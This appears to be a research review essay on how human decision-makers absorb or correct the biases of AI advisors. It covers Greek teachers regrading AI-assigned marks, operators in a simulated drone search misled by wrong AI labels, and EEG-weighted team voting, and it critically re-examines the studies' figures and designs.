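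Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did find one among 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI, and a list of which answers were right. The grade was too harsh for some of the teachers, whose student had four of five answers correct and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others, whose student had only one correct and deserved a 2. Teachers then gave their own grade.

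The table shows the average gap between the teachers' grades and the fair grade. A teacher who accepted the 5 would have a gap of 3 points.

| | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left harsh grades further from the fair mark when they believed an AI, rather than a colleague, had given them. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap left when teachers believed the grade was a colleague's. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. The AI label had no significant effect for lenient grades, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.4 points in the same direction. In a combined analysis, the label had a significantly larger effect for harsh grades than for lenient ones.

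Teachers' corrections stayed too close to the grade they had been shown, even when it came from a colleague. They left an average gap of 1.38 points from the fair grade when correcting a colleague's harsh grade, and a larger gap when correcting a lenient one, although the list made the fair grade easy to work out. The AI label increased the remaining error, but most of that error had nothing to do with AI.

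Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect on harsh grades to teachers seeing the AI as competent. This is puzzling because teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague on average, whichever way the error went. They also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been partly justifying what they had already done. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

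Each teacher saw only one error, so the study can't show how people respond to an AI that is always harsh. It does suggest that teachers would correct consistently harsh marks less if they came from an AI than if they came from a colleague. According to Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), future projects will examine whether AI reduces or amplifies teachers' own grading biases.

### A lean under high workload

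None of these experiments varied workload. The dots and faces appeared only briefly, which limited what people could see, but participants had no other task to attend to. The tissue images were so easy that people working alone got nearly all of them right. Goulas and colleagues say that time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on an AI or prompt stronger independent judgement, but they did not test this.

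High workload could plausibly make people follow an advisor's lean more but absorb it less. If busy people accept more of the advice, their decisions will immediately show more of its lean. But to absorb the lean, people have to take in the advisor's answers and adjust their own standard, and they may do less of both when distracted. In that case, they would make more biased decisions with the advisor but recover faster once it was gone.

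Researchers could test this fairly easily with Glickman and Sharot's dot task by having half the participants remember a string of digits while working with the leaning and noisy algorithms. They would need to measure both the joint answers and people's own estimates, because workload might affect them differently.

### Correcting a known lean

With reliable feedback, a consistent bias may be the easiest error to deal with. A teacher who learns that the AI always marks a point too low can add a point. If the errors of Glickman and Sharot's biased algorithm were spread evenly between 0 and 49 points, subtracting 25 from every estimate would reduce its average error from 25 points to about 12, making it more accurate than the participants, who were off by 15 points when working alone. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not improve the noisy algorithm.

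People wouldn't need many confirmed answers to work out the correction. With ten, their estimate of that algorithm's bias would typically be within about 4.5 points of the truth. The correction is also the same every time, so a busy person could apply it with little effort. If an algorithm gives yes-or-no labels instead of numbers, however, people can't subtract the bias and know only which label to doubt.

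There is less evidence that people make such corrections. The students in the pasteurisation plant could have corrected for the pump's constant error, but apparently never identified it.

Erlei and colleagues gave 611 people training rounds with feedback in a simulated farming task. Participants forecast how much water two crops needed and could delegate either forecast to an AI. They had a good rule of thumb for one crop but had to work out their own for the other. When the AI made systematic errors on a crop, people delegated that crop less often. For the crop with the rule of thumb, only people who could outperform the AI cut back, which was sensible. For the other, harder crop, people cut back regardless of their own accuracy.

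Systematic errors on the harder crop also made people delegate the easier crop to the AI less, although its forecasts for that crop were as good as possible. Feedback therefore made the errors noticeable, but some people responded by giving up good advice too. The experiment didn't let people adjust the AI's forecasts, so it can't show whether they would have corrected a consistent bias if they could.

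Feedback also has to come from people the AI hasn't influenced. If a school checks its AI's marks against those of teachers who have used it for a year, both sets may be too low, and the check will miss the error. If the school then retrains the AI on those teachers' marks, the face experiment suggests that the bias could grow. Hiding the AI's marks while teachers grade a sample may not be enough, because the teachers may still apply the standard they learned from it. A safer check would use marks from someone who has never worked with the AI.

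## Misleading cues in a simulated drone search

People who all use the same AI are a poor check on its errors. In the first drone experiment by Baker and colleagues, even the majority view among eight operators was usually wrong about an object the AI had mislabelled. Baker and colleagues proposed a follow-up comparing consistent AI errors with intermittent ones, but their published figures suggest that operators have so far encountered only intermittent errors.

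### Wrong labels in the dark

Twenty people took part in the first experiment, but the analysis included only 17 because of poor recordings and technical problems. They wore virtual reality headsets that showed the view from a drone flying 25 metres above the ground. Each person completed three eight-minute blocks in daylight and three in the dark, the high-workload condition. Every block contained 50 objects, 20 of them targets. The drone flew itself, so participants only had to classify what they saw. The frame showed the AI's colour from the start and turned white half a second before the 2.5-second limit. After each answer, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

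Baker and colleagues have released two versions of the paper, and some results differ considerably between them. The operators' 43.5% accuracy on mislabelled objects in the dark comes from the revised version.

The experiment didn't measure the operators' accuracy without the AI, but a later one gives a rough estimate. *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 people who did much the same task, and it mentions no AI labels. They judged 77.6% of objects correctly in the dark and 93.8% in daylight. If the operators in the first experiment would have been equally accurate without the AI, a wrong label lowered their accuracy in the dark by about 34 percentage points.

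Individual scores varied widely around the average. The best operator in each simulated team of eight judged 82.6% of the mislabelled objects correctly. If all operators were equally good and each saw about 25 mislabelled objects, the best of eight would typically score about 58% through luck alone. Some operators therefore seem to have judged mislabelled objects about as well as people who had no labels. They may have been good at spotting the AI's errors or may have ignored it. Their individual scores on correctly labelled objects would help to show which, but the paper gives only averages.

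Operators' confidence was a poor guide to whether the AI had misled them. In the original version of the paper, the correlation between confidence and accuracy on mislabelled objects was only 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match.

However, that correlation may not describe only mislabelled objects. For the same trials, Baker and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.017 (p = 0.38) between a brain signal and answering correctly, which implies a sample of roughly 2,700 answers. Together, the 17 operators gave about 2,550 answers in the dark, and only a little over 400 of those can have been about mislabelled objects.

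### How systematic were the errors?

Baker and colleagues call the wrong labels "systematically misleading" and refer to them as deception. A reader could take this to mean that the AI was always wrong, or always wrong about one kind of object. The accuracy figures rule out the first reading. If w is the share of objects that the AI mislabelled, then

overall accuracy = (1 − w) × accuracy with correct labels + w × accuracy with wrong labels

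which can be rearranged as

w = (accuracy with correct labels − overall accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with wrong labels)

In the dark, the AI mislabelled roughly one object in six, or about 25 of the 150 that each operator saw. This rate can be worked out from the accuracy figures. In the revised version, simulated eight-person majorities correctly judged 99.00% of correctly labelled objects, 42.65% of mislabelled ones and 89.35% overall, so the share mislabelled was (99.00 − 89.35) / (99.00 − 42.65), or about 17%. The original version's figures for two-person teams, 91.74%, 44.41% and 84.35%, give about 16%.

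The description of the method fits this estimate. Baker and colleagues deliberately varied only the workload between blocks, and they mention no block in which the AI was always wrong. They don't state how reliable the AI was, but in their second experiment they programmed one AI to be right 78% of the time and another to be right 90% of the time, an average error rate of 16%.

"Systematically" may mean that the errors were planned and the same for everyone. Baker and colleagues describe the procedure as standardised, and they built their simulated teams only from people who had seen the same object. The AI was wrong on every trial in their main analysis only because they selected the trials on which it was wrong.

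None of this would have given operators a pattern to learn. They saw an occasional wrong label among many correct ones, and the paper describes no rule for which objects the AI mislabelled. It also doesn't say how many errors were missed targets and how many were false alarms, so they may have been mostly one type. Still, the experiment appears to have tested intermittent errors. A follow-up would mainly need to add an AI that makes the same number of errors on a kind of object that operators can recognise.

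### Why a majority didn't help

A group's majority vote is usually more accurate than its individual members. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), each person must be right more often than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated.

The drone operators appear to meet the first condition, since they judged 84.5% of all objects correctly in the dark. If eight such people made errors independently, their majority vote would be correct about 98.6% of the time, with a coin toss to settle ties. The simulated teams were correct only 89.35% of the time.

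The wrong labels explain nearly all of this gap. Suppose the AI mislabels 16% of objects, each operator is right on 92% of correctly labelled objects and 43.5% of mislabelled ones, and operators make their errors independently of one another once they have seen the label. The table compares the result of these assumptions with the simulated teams.

| | One operator | Majority of eight, calculated | Majority of eight, simulated by Baker and colleagues |
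|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 92% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Wrong label | 43.5% | 36% | 42.6% |
| All objects | 84% | 90% | 89.4% |

Voting removes almost all errors on correctly labelled objects, but it doesn't correct errors on mislabelled ones because most operators get those wrong. Under these assumptions, adding more operators would reduce the majority's accuracy on mislabelled objects towards zero. The simulated teams did slightly better than 36%, perhaps because some of the mislabelled objects were easy enough for most people to get right.

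The operators didn't need to talk to each other for this to happen. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, point out that the meaning of independence depends on the circumstances, including evidence that everyone sees. The frame around the object is such evidence. *Jury theorems* gives a version of the independence condition that holds some feature of the situation fixed, such as the correct answer. The drone operators' judgments could be independent for each combination of object and label, and the operators could still fail together whenever the label was wrong.

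The AI may therefore have helped individual operators while making teams worse. Operators with labels judged 84.5% of objects in the dark correctly, while people in the later experiment judged 77.6% correctly. But if eight people were each right 77.6% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 95% of the time, above the 89.35% that teams with the AI reached. Real errors are seldom fully independent, so 95% is probably too high. Still, simulated teams of 16 in the later experiment reached at least 94%.

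Voting could help again if the AI's errors followed a rule that all eight operators knew, because they could then ignore the labels on the affected objects and vote on their own judgement. It could also help if each operator used a different AI, as long as the AIs didn't make the same mistakes. Wrong labels would then mislead different operators about different objects, and the majority could outvote those who were misled. Baker and colleagues didn't test either arrangement.

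Research on forecasting also suggests that sharing information leads people to make the same errors more than sharing a way of working does. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Pairs who had only received the same training were wrong together no more often than pairs with different training. Team membership may not have been random, so something else about the teams could have caused the difference. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of shared source that many people consult privately. Members of a group may therefore think they have reached their views separately when they have all asked the same system.

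A shared advisor can also make people's errors less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which people who had AI help while diagnosing made fewer errors in common than people who had no AI (25.7 versus 47.1 on the study's measure of common errors). One likely reason is that people already tend to fail on the same hard cases, and a good AI corrects many of those errors. An advisor makes a group's errors more alike only if it introduces more shared errors than it removes.

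### Fast and slow labels

In the second experiment, every block was dark, but the AI was either fast or slow. The fast AI labelled each object immediately and was right 78% of the time, while the slow AI's label appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds after the frame and was right 90% of the time. Operators completed three blocks with each, so they would have seen about 33 wrong labels from the fast AI and 15 from the slow one. They correctly judged 50.2% of the objects that the fast AI mislabelled and 61.1% of those that the slow AI mislabelled.

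Operators using the fast AI scored 50.2% on mislabelled objects. They would have scored 0% if they had followed every wrong label, so Baker and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that the fast AI led to "blind compliance". If operators either followed the label without looking at the object or ignored the label and were right 77.6% of the time, they would have followed the fast AI blindly on about 35% of mislabelled objects and the slow AI on about 21%.

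Other research suggests that people are less easily misled if they form their own view first. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews studies in which people saw the AI's answer before or after making a provisional decision, and reports that they followed wrong recommendations less when they decided first. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compares the same two sequences in the diagnosis of animals from clinical images. Showing the AI's findings straight away carried a higher risk that people would stay too close to them, although the effect was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings.

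The order of advice and decision may matter more when people are in a hurry. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports an experiment in which people under time pressure overrelied more on advice they saw before deciding than on other kinds of assistance. People without time pressure didn't show this difference.

The slow drone AI gave operators time to form their own view, though nobody asked them to. In the later experiment without AI labels, people took an average of 1.4 seconds to answer in the dark, so many operators with the slow AI had probably decided before its label appeared. Some may have already pressed the button, in which case the label could neither mislead nor help them.

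A system can also give people time by delaying their decision instead of the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which people whose trust in the AI was high had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before making a final decision. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their accuracy. When trust was low, people instead saw a message saying the AI was thinking for ten seconds before the recommendation appeared, but they were no less likely to reject good advice. A drone operator who has only 2.5 seconds can't wait ten, so a delay that long would suit only slower work.

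The drone experiment can't isolate the effect of timing, because the slow AI was also more accurate. Higher accuracy should normally make people trust an AI more and so follow more of its wrong labels, as the students judging shapes did with their more reliable aid. If so, the delay helped operators more than the 11-point difference suggests. But the two AIs presumably mislabelled different objects, and the 15 that the slow AI mislabelled may have been easier to recognise. Baker and colleagues could separate speed from accuracy by adding a fast AI that is right 90% of the time and a slow one that is right 78%.

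The team results are harder to interpret. Simulated teams of eight reached 74.1% with the fast AI and 100% with the slow one, apparently on mislabelled objects. But for every possible team of eight drawn from 17 operators to be right by simple majority, at least 13 operators (76%) must be right, even if all ties count as right. That is well above the 61.1% that Baker and colleagues report for individuals.

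They may have weighted the votes in these teams. Or the individual figure may count late answers as errors, while the team figures leave them out. Late answers would be unsurprising with the slow AI, because an operator who waited for its label could have as little as 0.9 seconds left to respond.

The second experiment may also not be an independent test of the first. The participant figures are the same in both papers, so the same people may have taken part in both experiments.

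### Weighting votes by brain activity

Baker and colleagues ran these experiments mainly to find out whether recordings of brain activity could protect a team from wrong labels. Operators wore caps with 32 electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). In the first experiment, the researchers took the recording from 0.2 seconds before each frame appeared to 0.8 seconds after and measured features such as how much the signal varied and how strong certain brain rhythms were. They then trained a program for each operator to predict from these features whether that operator's answer would be right. In the simulated teams, these predictions replaced the operators' votes, and more certain predictions counted for more.

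In the revised version of the paper, teams of eight that used this method judged 68.3% of the mislabelled objects correctly, about 26 percentage points better than a simple majority vote but 14 points worse than the best operator in the team.

In the original version, Baker and colleagues reported a figure of 98% and concluded that the brain signals outperformed even the best operator. They had applied each program to all of the operator's answers, including those it had learned from. A program can do well on such a test by memorising quirks of the recordings. They also compared the result with the best operator's 92% accuracy on all objects, when they should have used that operator's accuracy on mislabelled objects alone. In the second experiment, they used only predictions for answers that the program hadn't seen during training.

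Eight independent signals that were each right about 59% of the time would be enough to produce even 68.3%, so the signal from each person need not have been strong. Individual signals were also weak in the later experiment, where Baker and colleagues predicted with 61.4% accuracy whether people's answers in the dark were right. The program correctly classified 64.8% of correct answers but only 46.3% of errors. Calling every answer correct would have scored about 78% but found no errors.

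These results provide little evidence about how resilient the operators themselves were. The researchers analysed the recordings after the experiment, so no operator received a warning or had a chance to reconsider. At most, the recordings suggest that the operators' brains registered something that their answers didn't reflect, such as a conflict between the label and the object.

Baker and colleagues describe this activity as insulated from the AI's influence because it comes before the operator's response. But in the first experiment, the coloured label appeared at the start of the frame, so the operator could already see it during most of the recording. The program may have detected hesitation or effort, which could be useful even if the label influenced it.

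Asking people how sure they are may work better when no AI is misleading them. In the later experiment, the researchers looked at objects on which a simulated team's votes were almost evenly split. In the dark, teams of 16 were 99.4% accurate when votes were weighted by confidence and 88.2% accurate when they were weighted by brain signals. In the original version of the first paper, weighting by confidence gave teams of eight an accuracy of only 51% on mislabelled objects. Wrong labels may therefore make people more confident in wrong answers, although the two analyses covered different objects and team sizes.

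Brain signals have the advantage of being available before anyone answers. But in daylight, weighting by them reduced accuracy on the split votes to about 10%. People made so few errors in daylight that the program had little chance to learn to recognize them. A team would therefore need to know when to switch the system off.

### The missing daylight results

These figures don't show how workload affects people's response to wrong labels. The first experiment included three daylight blocks, but the paper doesn't report how often operators were right about mislabelled objects during those blocks. The second experiment had no daylight blocks.

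Comparing daylight with darkness would still not isolate the effect of workload, because operators have good reason to defer to the AI more when they can see less. Adding a task in daylight, such as listening for a call sign on the radio, would be a better test of workload.

The order of the blocks creates a smaller problem. According to the second paper, every participant alternated between low and high workload, starting with low. Operators therefore had one more block of practice before each dark block than before the preceding daylight block, and they may also have been more tired. The paper's description fits the first experiment but contradicts the design of the second, in which all the blocks were dark, so it is unclear in what order operators used the fast and slow AIs. If they used the fast one first, practice could explain some of their better performance with the slow one.

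The number of simulated decisions also makes the team results look more certain than they are. Seventeen people can form 24,310 teams of eight, which gave Baker and colleagues more than seven million team decisions to analyse. But these teams reuse the same 17 people's answers, and the main result depends on about 25 mislabelled objects. A different set of objects or operators could change that result noticeably, however small the reported p-values are. Real teams might also do better or worse than simulated ones, because their members could discuss an object or persuade each other to accept a wrong label.

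Baker and colleagues could learn something about workload without another experiment. One of their figures compares brain activity on mislabelled objects in daylight and in the dark, so they presumably have the daylight answers too. If the AI was wrong equally often in both conditions, each operator saw about 25 mislabelled objects in daylight. Comparing accuracy on those objects with the 93.8% that people achieved in daylight without labels would show whether wrong labels reduce accuracy more in the dark.
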